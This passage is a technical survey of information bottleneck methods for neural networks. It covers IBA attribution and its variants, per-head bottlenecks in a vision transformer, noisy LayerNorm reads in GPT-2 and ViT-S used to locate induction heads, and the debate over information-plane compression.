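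Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST's handwritten digits, with a code of 256 numbers. At β = 0.001, the error rate was 1.13%, against 1.38% for a network without the bottleneck. Above a β of about 0.01, the error rose sharply because the code could no longer carry the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. In the best networks, the upper bound on the information in the code was 10 to 100 bits. The training set contains 60,000 images, so a code can carry at most 15.9 bits about which of them the network received. For those images, a bound near 100 bits must be far above the true amount of information.

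Because the code had just two numbers, the researchers could plot each image as an ellipse. When the penalty on information was moderate, the ellipses for images of the same digit overlapped heavily, but the network still classified well. The penalty had removed differences between images that don't affect their labels.

### Information Bottleneck Attribution

A bottleneck can also explain a trained network. Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction, usually as a heat map over an image. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) proposed such a method, Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA).

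1. Choose a layer of the frozen network and estimate the mean m and standard deviation s of each of its units over many images.
2. For the image in question, replace each activation R with Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with that unit's mean and standard deviation. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise passes.
3. Start with every λ at about 0.993, so that the prediction hardly changes.
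4. Adjust the mask of λ values by gradient descent to lower the cross-entropy for the target class plus β times the information charge. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Add up the charge over all channels at each location, and enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image.

The optimization takes ten steps with ten noisy copies of the image. Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask, because an unblurred mask overfits to a grid that reflects which positions the later layers skip.

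The charge uses the same bound as before, with the unit's own Gaussian as the prior. For an activation that lies t standard deviations from its mean, it is

−ln(1 − λ) + ½ [λ²t² + (1 − λ)² − 1] nats.

At λ = 0.5, an activation at the mean scores 0.46 bit and one three standard deviations from the mean scores 2.08 bits. The score therefore depends on the activation as well as on the noise. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the noise scale as the attribution, which leaves out the activation's effect.

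The mixture has the same variance as the original activation only when it is all activation or all noise. An equal mixture of the two has half that variance, because independent fluctuations partly cancel. The prior also treats the units as independent, although neighbouring channels often respond to the same things. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption overestimates the information, so the estimate is still a valid upper bound.

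### What a score near zero guarantees

According to the paper's abstract, regions scored close to zero "are not necessary for the network's decision", but the method guarantees something narrower. If the charge at a location is exactly zero, later layers receive only noise from it, and if the prediction survives, the other locations were enough. Schulz and colleagues add, just after defining the charge, that the network might still use the location when there is no noise. For example, in a picture with two dogs, the mask can erase either one and keep the prediction "dog", even though the original network responded to both.

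A near-zero charge is also a weaker guarantee than a zero charge, because small amounts add up. In the ResNet-50 experiments, the bottleneck layer had about 400,000 units, and the average charge at the recommended β was 0.098 per unit. This totals about 39,000 bits, or about 57,000 if the average is in nats, while identifying one of a thousand classes takes about 10 bits. Most of the total is slack or information irrelevant to the class, and locations with only a small fraction of a bit each could together be enough to identify the class.

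A unit in a middle layer responds to a wide patch of pixels, not just those at its own location. Information about an object can therefore reach units centred outside the object before noise is added, and blocking only the units over the object leaves that information in place.

The most serious complication is that IBA chooses its mask to favour a given class, so the mask adds information about the label. A bottleneck in the sense of Tishby and colleagues requires that the code depend on the label only through the input, an assumption that *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) examines in detail. When the mask was optimized for the true label, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.0% to 98.4%. Schulz and colleagues explain that the mask removes evidence against the correct class. But for more than a fifth of the images, the heat map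 then accounts for a correct prediction that the original network didn't make. Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the mask without seeing the label, and with the same β accuracy fell to 66.0%.

IBA finds one set of locations that is sufficient for a chosen answer when noise replaces the rest. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the original network ignored the other locations. A wider problem is whether noise added after training gives a faithful picture of a network at all.

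### Tests of the heat maps

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines. In one test, they measured what share of the highest-scored pixels fell inside the object's bounding box, using 11,849 ImageNet images in which the object covers less than a third of the picture. On ResNet-50, IBA reached 0.62, compared with 0.47 for the best competitor and 0.17 for random scores. Maps that mark the object score well on this test, but the network may have relied on other parts of the image.

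Another test replaced image tiles with a constant value, either the highest-scored first or the lowest-scored first, and measured how much the prediction's decline differed between the two orders. IBA was clearly best on VGG-16, an older network, but roughly level with a method called Guided Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 (0.572 against 0.565 with small tiles, 0.571 against 0.577 with larger ones). The researchers had tuned IBA's settings on this measure but used the published settings for its competitors, so a small lead is weak evidence that IBA is better.

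Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, tested explanations without relying on human judgements of what matters. They started from an image of random noise and optimized small patches in it until the network responded in a known way, so the right answer was known too. For instance, one patch might raise the score for class A, while another raised the score for class B and left A unchanged whether or not the first patch was there. A good explanation of A should give the second patch no credit. IBA passed this test, and a test of whether its map changes with the class, but only with the bottleneck at the final layer. When two patches were each sufficient for the same class, IBA tended to miss one that contributed, which is the same redundancy problem as in the example of the two dogs.

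### Later versions

Several later papers adapt this method. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied it to language models, where it outperformed two common attribution methods on four datasets. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Zhang, Li and colleagues placed a bottleneck on the input itself, which gives sharper maps and avoids the mismatch between locations and pixels. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) adapted the objective to models that match pictures with captions, and this version needs no class labels. *TIB* (2026) also works on such a model, but scales the noise by an estimate of the model's uncertainty about each sample.

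The choice of layer is a weakness of the original method. In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that IBA gave different maps for the same prediction at different layers, and that no single layer was best for most images. Their method, CoIBA, inserts noise at many layers at once (the fourth to the twelfth in a standard ViT-B) and shares one λ per image patch across those layers.

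CoIBA penalizes information only at the first of these layers. Hong and colleagues argue that this penalty also covers the later layers, because the information between successive noisy layers can only shrink with depth. The DPI doesn't imply that. Suppose a fair bit passes through a channel that flips it 10% of the time, and the next channel copies the result perfectly. The first pair of variables shares 0.53 bit and the next pair shares a full bit. Under the DPI, only the information about the original bit is guaranteed not to grow. Sharing one mask across the layers makes their noise more alike, but it doesn't fix the proof.

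CoIBA still did well in tests. Hong and colleagues deleted pixels from 6,000 images in order of importance and averaged the model's confidence as they went, so lower scores are better. For ViT-B, CoIBA scored 13.0 and IBA 17.2. When they instead inserted the important pixels first, where higher scores are better, CoIBA scored 62.6 and IBA 59.1. CoIBA also did better than all the baselines on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures with known correct explanations. The simplified charge gave better maps than a sum of charges over all layers, so it may be a good heuristic without being a bound.

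*IBCircuit* (2026) applies the idea to circuits, the sets of internal components responsible for a behaviour. The usual approach, activation patching, replaces the activations of individual components and measures the effect. The paper argues that patching treats components as independent and produces implausible activations. It instead uses a bottleneck to search for the whole circuit at once. Bottleneck noise can also produce implausible activations. IBA's noise, for instance, matches each unit's mean and variance but not the correlations between units.

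Training the network with the restriction in place can avoid this mismatch. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) changes how an image classifier is trained, then applies ordinary attribution methods to it. The resulting maps describe the new network rather than the one it replaces.

### A separate price for each input feature

A distributed bottleneck encodes each source of information separately, penalizes the information in each code, and passes all the codes to one decoder. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe the general problem, in which separate codes for several sources must jointly preserve information about Y. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) cites earlier work by Murphy and Bassett that used such bottlenecks to measure the importance of each variable in tabular data. When the penalty is high, the network uses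 none of the variables. As the penalty is lowered, the network begins to use the variables that improve the prediction most per nat.

Separate codes can require more bits than a joint one. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. A single encoder that receives both can send Y itself, which takes 1 bit. Separate encoders must each send their whole bit, 2 bits in total, because neither bit alone gives any information about Y. The amount each encoder sends correctly shows that both variables matter, which measuring each variable's mutual information with Y would miss. But if X₁ and X₂ are copies of each other, the network needs only one of them, and which one it uses may depend on the random initialization.

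### Thirty-six bottlenecks in a vision transformer

In the February 2026 study, Murphy applied separate information penalties to the messages inside a network. Since only attention moves information between image patches, penalizing the information it writes to the residual stream penalizes communication between patches.

The model was ViT-Tiny, which has 12 blocks with three attention heads each and a stream of 192 numbers per patch. Each of the 36 heads got its own bottleneck. For every patch, an encoder turns the head's output into a Gaussian, the network draws a sample from it, and a decoder turns the sample into an update for the stream. The training loss is the classification loss plus β times the sum of all the information penalties, which are measured against a standard Gaussian prior. Murphy trained a separate model from scratch for each value of β, for 1,000 epochs on ImageNet-100,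 a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The network predicts from the average over all patches, so it still works when attention sends nothing.

The sum of the charges limits the total information in the messages, even though later messages depend on earlier ones. By the chain rule, this total is the sum of what each message adds to those before it, and each addition is at most that message's average charge. The limit doesn't apply to the prediction as a whole, because every patch also has its own exact stream. Since a head can attend to the patch it writes to, part of the charge may be for information the patch already had.

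Without attention, the model classified 69.2% of the validation images correctly, and an unmodified ViT-Tiny reached 78.2%, each give or take 0.3 points over three training runs. All the communication between patches was therefore worth 9 points on this task. The models with bottlenecks filled the range between them:

- With about one nat for every ten patches, accuracy was 1 to 2 points higher than without attention. For an image of 196 patches, this is some 20 nats in total.
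- With about one nat per patch, accuracy rose by roughly another 2 points.
- With no charge at all (β = 0), the model came within about a point of the unmodified one. The encoders and decoders themselves seem to have a small cost.

Over much of the range, accuracy grew in proportion to the logarithm of the information, so each additional point of accuracy required several times as much communication as the last.

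Murphy also recorded which class each patch favoured. The study calculates the effective number of favoured classes as 1/Σp², where p is the share of patches that favour a given class. This equals 50 if the patches split evenly among 50 classes. Without attention, it often exceeded 50 for a single image. As the penalty on information fell, the patches agreed more and their individual scores became less extreme.

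At high β, most heads sent nothing. Murphy counted a head as active if its charge exceeded 0.01 nat for at least one patch in the validation set. One head was active at β = 10, four at β = 4, fourteen at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01. The single head at β = 10 was in the last block, and its charge was below 0.5 nat for 99% of patches. It was "first" only in the sense that it was active at the highest β, since the models at different β are separate and its layer comes last.

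This head's message was effectively a single number, positive or negative. Patches with strongly negative values seemed to belong to repeated patterns. To test this, Murphy took 1,024 images, chose a random patch in each, and pasted copies of it at 4, 16 or 64 other places. The more copies there were, the further the message moved in the negative direction. One head at β = 4 responded similarly, while another showed no systematic effect. This is better evidence than a gallery of examples because Murphy varied only the amount of repetition. The test doesn't show how the message helps classification. Since only one MLP block and the final average follow this head, its message can change only the vote of the patch that receives it.

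All three training runs at β = 10 produced a head that seemed to respond to repetition. Murphy compared these heads using a normalized score that Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett had developed to measure the information shared between noisy representations, and found high agreement across the runs. One head at β = 4 and one at β = 1 carried a weaker version of the same information. Otherwise, the four heads at β = 4 had few close matches among the fourteen at β = 1, so a full inventory of a restricted model may reveal little about a less restricted one.

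The form of the penalty may also favour this type of message. A patch incurs no penalty when its update matches the prior, so a tag that incurs 2 nats but goes to only 1% of patches adds an average of 0.02 nat per patch. Murphy notes that the results partly depend on the Gaussian form of the bottlenecks.

### Locations, heads and features compared

| What has a price | Network | What the result describes |
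|---|---|---|
| Each location in a layer (IBA) | Trained without noise, then frozen | Locations sufficient for one answer on one image |
| Each head's message (Murphy) | Trained with the charge | Communication worth its cost across a dataset |
| Each input variable (distributed bottleneck) | Trained with the charge | Variables, and how much of each, that suffice to predict the target |

Of the three, only IBA examines a network already in use, but its conclusion about that network is the least secure because the noise and the mask both change how the network runs. Murphy's charges apply to the model as it runs, so a silent head does contribute almost nothing there. An ordinary ViT-Tiny is not trained to communicate so sparingly, and it may use heads that detect repetition for something else or not have them. Charges on input variables reveal more about the data than about any mechanism, because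 very different networks could make the same use of the same variables.

All three results depend on β, which has no correct value. IBA's maps go blank if β is too high, and Murphy needed a new model for each value. The alternative is to fix the amount of noise in advance, as with noisy LayerNorm reads. This puts a hard limit on the information in each read but doesn't encourage the network to use less.

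## Noisy LayerNorm reads in pretrained transformers

In the August 2026 study, Murphy added noise to every LayerNorm in a pretrained transformer, then retrained the model to reproduce its original predictions. In the retrained GPT-2 small and ViT-S, every block works from noisy values, so we can calculate how much two inputs overlap at each of the 25 LayerNorm reads. This method adds only 25 trainable numbers, one per read, whereas Murphy's February study needed an encoder and a decoder for every attention head.

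### Adding noise on the sphere

For a residual stream u, the noisy read is

z = n(u), v = n(z + η),

where n is LayerNorm's normalization step and η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. LayerNorm's learned gain and shift then act on v, and the block receives the result. Each of the 25 reads has its own σ.

The first normalization fixes the size of the signal, and the second returns the noisy vector to the sphere, giving it the length the block normally receives. The second step doesn't reduce an observer's accuracy in guessing between two equally likely states, because the best guess is the state at the smaller angle to the noisy vector, and rescaling doesn't change angles.

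When vectors have hundreds of coordinates, the noise turns almost every one by about the same angle. The noise vector has a length of about σ√d and is nearly perpendicular to z, which has length √d, so the tangent of the angle is about σ. The table gives values for GPT-2 small. The last column is the chance that an ideal observer correctly identifies, from one noisy read, which of two equally likely states 5° apart was read.

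| σ | Typical turn | Limit on information per read | Best guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3° | 2,300 nats | almost always |
| 0.5 | 27° | 617 nats | 99% |
| 1 | 45° | 266 nats | 89% |
| 2 | 63° | 86 nats | 73% |
| 10.1 | 84° | 3.7 nats | 55% |

At σ = 0.5, the noise rotates the vector by more than five times the angle between the two states, but the observer still rarely confuses them, because nearly all of the rotation is orthogonal to the difference between the states.

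### A formula for the overlap

Murphy approximates the distribution of a noisy read with the von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution, which plays a role on the sphere similar to that of a Gaussian in ordinary space. After rescaling the sphere to radius 1, its density is

p(v|u) = C_p(κ) exp(κ μ·v),

where μ is the direction of the exact state, κ is the concentration and C_p(κ) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The dimension p is d − 1, because LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean removes one. A large κ keeps the reads close to μ, and κ = 0 spreads them evenly over the sphere. Murphy chooses κ for each σ so that the average cosine between a noisy read and the exact state is the same under both distributions. Murphy also compared the mean and spread of the angles that the two distributions produce over a range of noise levels.

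The approximation gives a simple formula for the Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC). For two states with directions μ₁ and μ₂, the square root of the product of the densities is

C_p(κ) exp(κ · ½(μ₁ + μ₂)·v).

This has the shape of another vMF density, which points midway between the two states. The vector ½(μ₁ + μ₂) is shorter than 1, so the new concentration is lower:

κ′ = κ √((1 + μ₁·μ₂)/2).

The exponential integrates to 1/C_p(κ′), and therefore

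BC = C_p(κ) / C_p(κ′).

For a vector of three numbers, the sphere is a circle. With κ = 4, two states 60° apart have a BC of 0.63 and two on opposite sides have a BC of 0.09.

### The rate and what it counts

Murphy calls the limit on the information in one read its rate. It equals the entropy of a uniform distribution on the sphere minus the entropy of the noise around one state. Under the vMF approximation, this is

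R = κρ + ln C_p(κ) − ln C_p(0),

where ρ is the average cosine. For GPT-2 small it is within about a nat of (767/2) ln(1 + 1/σ²), the capacity of a Gaussian channel with 767 coordinates and a signal of average squared size 1.

Let U be the stream, varying over both inputs and earlier noise, and V the noisy read. The gap between the rate and the actual information is

R − I(U;V) = D(p_V ‖ uniform),

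where p_V is the distribution of noisy reads over all inputs. If the reads fell evenly over half the sphere, the rate would be 1 bit too high. In high dimensions the gap can be much larger. For GPT-2 small, reads that always stayed within 60° of one direction would occupy so little of the sphere that the rate would be more than 160 bits too high.

Most of the language results come from a model whose 25 reads at each position have a total rate of 1.5 × 10⁴ nats, an average of 600 nats (866 bits) per read. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token carries at most 15.6 bits. The average read's limit is therefore higher than the information in 55 tokens chosen uniformly at random. Ordinary text is far more predictable, so it carries less information per token.

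The rate also includes information about noise. After the first block, noise from earlier blocks makes the stream vary from run to run even when the input stays the same, and a precise later read captures part of that variation. If every input led to the same state apart from this noise, the read could carry hundreds of nats about the stream and none about the input. So a rate of 600 nats doesn't mean that the model needs, or even has, 600 nats of information about the text at that point.

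### Dividing a fixed budget

Murphy fixes the total rate B before training and lets the model divide it. Each read has a trainable number a_t, and its share of the total is

B_t = B · exp(a_t) / Σ exp(a_s),

with the sum running over all 25 reads. If all the numbers are equal, each read gets 1/25 of the budget. Raising one of them by ln 2 gives its read 2/26 and leaves 1/26 for each of the others. A lookup table converts every share into the corresponding σ. Training can therefore make one read more precise only by making others noisier.

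Training starts from the original weights and adjusts all of them together with the 25 shares. The only objective is distillation, which trains the noisy model (the student) to match the predictions of a frozen copy of the original (the teacher). The loss is D(teacher ‖ student) between their predicted distributions, averaged over inputs. It measures how far the noise has moved the model from its previous behaviour, whether or not the original predictions were correct.

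σ starts at about 0.05 and reaches its final level over the first 6 of 25 epochs. For GPT-2, the full run covers about 2 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in windows of 512 tokens. Murphy turned off dropout, a training technique that randomly removes parts of the activations, because it would have added noise that the rate doesn't include. For ViT-S, an epoch is one pass through ImageNet, and a run twice as long didn't change the overall results. The noise also stayed on during all accuracy tests.

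### How much noise the models tolerated

Both models stayed close to their originals until the total rate fell to about 10⁴ nats. Above that rate, the divergence from the original could be as small as a few hundredths of a nat. An average divergence of 0.02 nat means the average total variation (TV) between the noisy and original models' predictions is at most 0.1. Below about 10⁴ nats, the distillation loss rose steadily and task performance got worse.

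The bend in the curve comes at about the same rate for both models, but at different noise levels. A budget of 10⁴ nats, divided evenly, allows 400 nats per read, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.74 in GPT-2 small and 0.38 in ViT-S, whose streams have half as many coordinates. Because the weights had 25 epochs to adapt to the noise, the bend reflects the resolution of a retrained model, although Murphy suggests treating it as a probe of the original model's "operating resolution".

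The learned shares were fairly even across the middle of both networks, with exceptions near the beginning and end. The final read, which produces the prediction, received the most precision. Attention reads generally received less than MLP reads in the same layer, possibly because attention averages over several positions, which cancels some of the noise.

A larger share means precision was more useful at that read. It doesn't measure how much information the block received about the input, because the streams may occupy a larger part of the sphere at some depths than at others. If all the states at one read lie close together, the model needs a higher rate there to separate the same inputs.

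The implementation limits how noisy a read can be, because the functions in the vMF formula eventually become too small for the computer to represent. In GPT-2 the limit is σ = 10.1, and some reads reached it. With 1.5 × 10⁴ nats, these were both reads in layer 1 and the attention read in layer 11, counting from zero. With the same rate as an even σ of 1, five of the 25 reads reached the limit, and with the same rate as an even σ of 8, 22 did. A read at this limit still has a rate of 3.7 nats, and an ideal observer could use it to distinguish two states at right angles about 97% of the time, so even the noisiest reads still transmit some information. In ViT-S the limit is σ = 76.6, which leaves a rate of only 0.03 nat.

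### Local and effective posteriors

The vMF formula gives what Murphy calls the local posterior, the distribution of a read around one exact state of the stream. But the stream depends on the noise in earlier reads, so one input can lead to many states. The effective posterior is the distribution of the read for a given input once that earlier noise is included. It's an average of many local posteriors and can be much broader than any of them.

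Murphy compares two inputs under the same earlier noise and averages the BC of their local posteriors over several sequences of draws. This gives a lower bound on the overlap of the effective posteriors, which can be far higher. Suppose one read receives 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, the block multiplies the noisy value by 10, and both this read and the next add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Under the same earlier noise, the values reaching the next read always differ by 10, so the BC of the local posteriors is about 0.000004. The effective posteriors also include the variation from the earlier noise, which the block amplifies to a standard deviation of 10, so their BC is about 0.88.

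With shared noise, the values entering the second read are always exactly 10 apart, and the BC is about 0.000004. But an observer of the second read doesn't know the earlier noise, which the block has also multiplied by 10. The effective posteriors therefore have a BC of 0.88, almost the same as at the first read.

The estimate gets closer to the true value if we share only the first k noise draws and average over the others separately for each input. As k falls from the full number of earlier draws to zero, the BC rises from the fully shared estimate to the overlap of the effective posteriors. But each reduction in k replaces a simple distribution with a mixture of many, for which there is no convenient formula.

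Murphy measured how much of the variation at each MLP read came from earlier noise. In ViT-S, the streams for image patches accumulated a lot of this noise. The CLS stream, from which the model predicts the class, accumulated less noise than its own reads added, so its local posteriors are a better guide. The final read is an exception because it adds so little noise that inherited noise makes up a large part of the total.

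Earlier noise can also create dependence between positions. To test whether this dependence mattered, Murphy ran the same input many times and, at a chosen layer, shuffled each position's stream among the runs. Every stream still came from a real run on that input, but streams at different positions no longer shared their noise history.

In ViT-S, shuffling reduced the distillation loss, more so in later layers. In GPT-2, shuffling in early layers was slightly harmful, by an amount that depended on the budget, while shuffling in later layers helped a little. Murphy suggests that an image classifier pools many partly redundant measurements, so independent errors cancel better. In a text generator, each position builds on the earlier ones, so consistency between them may matter more. No model can do this shuffling in a single pass, so the experiment is useful for understanding the noise but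 not for removing it.

### Changing an image by degrees

Since the CLS stream starts out the same for every image, any later difference between images must come from attention. Murphy took 200 ImageNet validation images and altered each one by blurring it, rotating its hues, adding random noise or reducing its contrast. Murphy then calculated the overlap between the CLS reads for the altered image and the original at several strengths of alteration.

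The study compared four kinds of image change at equal Euclidean pixel distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. At the MLP read in layer 6, blurring lowered the BC most and fading lowered it least. The same was broadly true at the final read, where all four changes were easier to detect. The model can therefore distinguish one altered image from the original much better than another that is equally far from it in pixels. Fading reduces contrast but leaves edges in place, while blurring removes fine detail.

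These curves come from a model with a total rate of 3.3 × 10³ nats, about a third of the rate at which performance starts to decline. At that rate, the noise makes moderate changes overlap, so the curves are smooth and easy to read, but it also stops the model from imitating the original closely. Murphy's ordering of the four changes therefore describes a degraded classifier, and the ordering may differ in the original.

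### How distinguishability can rise with depth

For text, Murphy changed a single word and followed the effect through the later ones. In one example, "A stranger suddenly appeared beside the tall iron front gate", the second version replaces "stranger" with "visitor". The two runs are identical at the first word, because GPT-2 can't look ahead, and differ at the second word from the embedding onward. Every later word has the same embedding in both versions, so its stream begins with complete overlap.

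In the later streams, the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln BC, generally rose with depth. With a budget of 1.5 × 10⁴ nats, it was high from an early layer onward. In a model with a smaller budget, the two versions remained more alike until the last layers.

The data-processing inequality (DPI) allows this because attention can copy the difference from the changed word's position, where the two sentences are easy to distinguish, into the streams for later words.

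Distinguishability can rise from one read to the next even if no new information arrives, because each read adds new noise to the exact stream. Suppose two normalized states are 2 units apart at two successive reads. If the first read has σ = 2 and the second has σ = 0.5, the BC falls from 0.88 to 0.14. We should expect a similar effect at the final read, which training made the most precise.

Shared noise can add to the rise. In the earlier example with the factor of 10, the measured BC fell almost to zero, although the effective posteriors overlapped as much as before. Some of the growth with depth in Murphy's graphs could come from blocks that magnify a difference together with the noise that hides it. Calculating the effective posteriors would show how much, but that is still the difficult part of the method.

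### What each attention head can distinguish

In GPT-2 small, a head's query, key and value have only 64 dimensions each. Computing them from the noisy read discards most of its 767 dimensions, so a distinction that is clear in the read may be lost in a particular head's projections. By the DPI, the BC after each projection is at least as high as it is in the read.

To calculate it, Murphy splits each matrix into two steps. One selects a 64-dimensional subspace, and the other stretches and rotates the result without losing anything. The second step is reversible and so doesn't affect the BC. What matters is only which subspace the head selects. Projecting a vMF distribution onto the subspace gives a density with an exact formula, and random sampling then gives the overlap. If g₁ and g₂ are the two projected densities, the BC is the average of

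2√(g₁g₂) / (g₁ + g₂)

over samples drawn half from one density and half from the other.

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so no single sample can dominate the average. The method is less reliable when the overlap is tiny, because almost all of the BC then comes from very rare samples. At a Bhattacharyya distance of 20 nats, for instance, the BC is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and any practical number of samples would probably miss these rare ones.

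Murphy then made 80 pairs of texts by replacing a noun in an OpenWebText sample with a random noun of the same category. For every head in layers 2 to 10 of the model with 1.5 × 10⁴ nats, the study calculated the fraction of the Bhattacharyya distance in the read that remained in the key. Random projections to 64 dimensions kept about 0.1 of the distance. This is roughly as expected, because a random 64-dimensional subspace of 767 dimensions contains on average 8% of a vector's squared length, and the Bhattacharyya distance is proportional to squared length for small differences.

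Most heads were close to this baseline. Seven heads in the middle layers kept clearly more, and six of them are connected to a known mechanism called induction.

### Induction heads

When a token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. For example, after "The stranger suddenly … The stranger", it raises the probability of "suddenly". Elhage and colleagues found such heads in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs.

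Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the mechanism takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the stream of the next token, so the stream at the first "suddenly" records that "stranger" came just before. The induction head puts this information into its key. At the second "stranger", its query matches the keys of positions that follow an earlier "stranger". The head therefore attends to "suddenly" and copies it to the output through the value.

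Replacing a noun should therefore affect an induction head's keys at the next position, because the head uses the previous word's identity in the key to find a match. The query and value at that position don't have to carry that identity, since the query represents the current word and the value is what the head would copy. Murphy's results fit this pattern closely. In six of the seven heads, the keys kept more than the baseline, while the queries and values stayed near it. Among the layer 5 heads, the keys' extra sensitivity also faded with distance from the changed word.

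Other tests provide the evidence that these are induction heads. Olsson and colleagues identify an induction head by showing a model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which they call prefix matching, and must make that token more likely in the output. Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* (2022) scores every head in about 40 models on this kind of attention, and five of Murphy's seven heads have high scores.

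The sixth is head 8 in layer 5, or 5.8. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced the answer through 26 heads and classified 5.5 and 6.9, two of the five heads above, as induction heads. They called 5.8 a fuzzy induction head. Apart from the token at the start of the text, it attended most to the word after the first "John", but with less than 10% of its attention.

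Wang and colleagues also tested which earlier heads affect the induction heads' keys. They replaced one earlier head's output at a time with that head's output for a sentence with different names, and let the change affect the model's answer only through those keys. The two heads with the largest effect, 2.2 and 4.11, attend mainly to the previous token. This is independent causal evidence that the keys carry the previous word. Wang and colleagues used an unmodified GPT-2, while Murphy measured the keys in the noisy version.

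The match is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if ten of the 108 heads compared had high induction scores, seven heads picked at random would include five or more of those ten less than once in 20,000 tries. But the experiment changed one word and looked at the keys immediately after it, where an induction head stores the information. The result confirms a mechanism that researchers already knew about, and a different kind of change might have singled out different heads.

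Heads 5.8 and 4.7 are more informative because prefix matching would have missed both. Their prefix-matching scores in the noisy model were close to zero, although their keys clearly distinguished the swapped words. Attention scores depend on how well queries and keys match on a particular test, while key overlap measures only whether the keys contain a difference that some query could use. The earlier label for 5.8 suggests that its sensitivity is related to induction. Head 4.7 has no such link, and its queries and values were also unusually sensitive, so it may respond to the changed word more generally.

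The connection to induction also doesn't fully describe what these heads do. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. It also finds that some induction heads require a long match with the earlier text and others only a short one, which might help explain why the sensitivity in layer 5 fades with distance instead of stopping after one word. Wang and colleagues found that in the sentences about Mary and John, the induction heads' outputs helped later heads avoid the repeated name by indicating where it had first appeared, a role we couldn't have inferred from a sensitive key.

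### How strongly the noise limits behaviour

Murphy kept only swaps with a Bhattacharyya distance of up to 50 nats at the attention read in layer 5, just after the changed word, because larger changes spread through the whole network and hid the differences between heads. Even 50 nats is a very large distance, corresponding to a BC of about 2 × 10⁻²². With σ = 0.5, two states at that distance are 10 units apart, or 20 standard deviations of the noise.

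For a swap near that limit, a head that keeps only a tenth of the distance still has 5 nats. The BC of its keys is then less than 0.01, and an ideal observer could identify which noun the text contained from a single noisy key more than 99% of the time. The baseline heads are therefore still sensitive to such a change, though less so than the seven that stand out. Their BC would be 0.9 only if the distance in the read were about 1 nat.

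A guarantee about behaviour requires much more overlap than the cutoff for the swaps does. Keeping the average probability of a next word within one percentage point takes a BC of 0.99995, which corresponds to a Bhattacharyya distance of about 0.00005 nat, a millionth of that cutoff.

The head results therefore only compare how much of a difference each head's keys preserve, within the same model and at the same noise level. They don't show that the noise forces any head, or the model as a whole, to treat the two nouns alike.

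## Measuring information from layer to layer

Murphy's rates are upper limits that depend only on the noise level. The information a layer actually carries about the input also depends on the data, so researchers usually have to estimate it from samples. The best-known estimates come from a dispute that began in 2017 over whether networks learn by discarding information about their inputs.

### The information plane

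Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked how much information each layer T of a small classifier carried about the input, I(X;T), and about the correct label, I(Y;T), during training. Each layer is a point on the information plane, a chart with these two quantities as its axes, and the point moves as the network trains.

The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units and learned to sort 4,096 equally likely inputs into two classes. Training seemed to have two phases. In the fitting phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In the compression phase, they lost information about the input but kept their information about the label.

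In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) sum up the resulting theory in three claims and dispute all of them. The claims are that training has these two phases, that compression causes good generalization (accuracy on inputs the network hasn't trained on), and that compression comes from the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each update from a small random batch of examples.

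The network contained no noise, so the true I(X;T) was 12 bits in every layer for almost any weights. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby got a changing value because they divided each hidden unit's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and calculated the information in the bin numbers. They used the bins only for the measurement, and the network ran without them. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with narrower and narrower bins, the curves for all the layers converged to 12 bits.

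The data-processing inequality (DPI) can't be used to determine whether networks compress, because it relates successive layers of one network at one moment. The compression phase is a change over time, and each training step produces a different channel.

### How bins can create a compression phase

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the two phases with the original code, then replaced the tanh units with ReLU units and trained the network again. Since a ReLU has no upper limit, they divided the range up to the largest value seen during training into 100 bins. This time, the information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they used an estimator that treats the activations as a mixture of Gaussians.

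A single neuron is enough to explain the difference. Let the input X have a standard normal distribution, let the neuron compute tanh(wX), and sort the output into 30 bins. With w = 0.01, every output is close to zero and falls into one of the two middle bins, so the binned information is 1 bit. With w = 1, the outputs spread over the whole range and the binned information is about 4.9 bits. With w = 100, almost every output is close to −1 or 1, and the binned information falls to about 1.15 bits. In all three cases the exact output determines X, so the true information is infinite.

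The weights of a tanh network typically start small and grow during training, so the binned information in its units can rise and fall in the same way. A ReLU unit maps half of these inputs to zero and spreads the other half further apart as w grows, so its binned information only rises.

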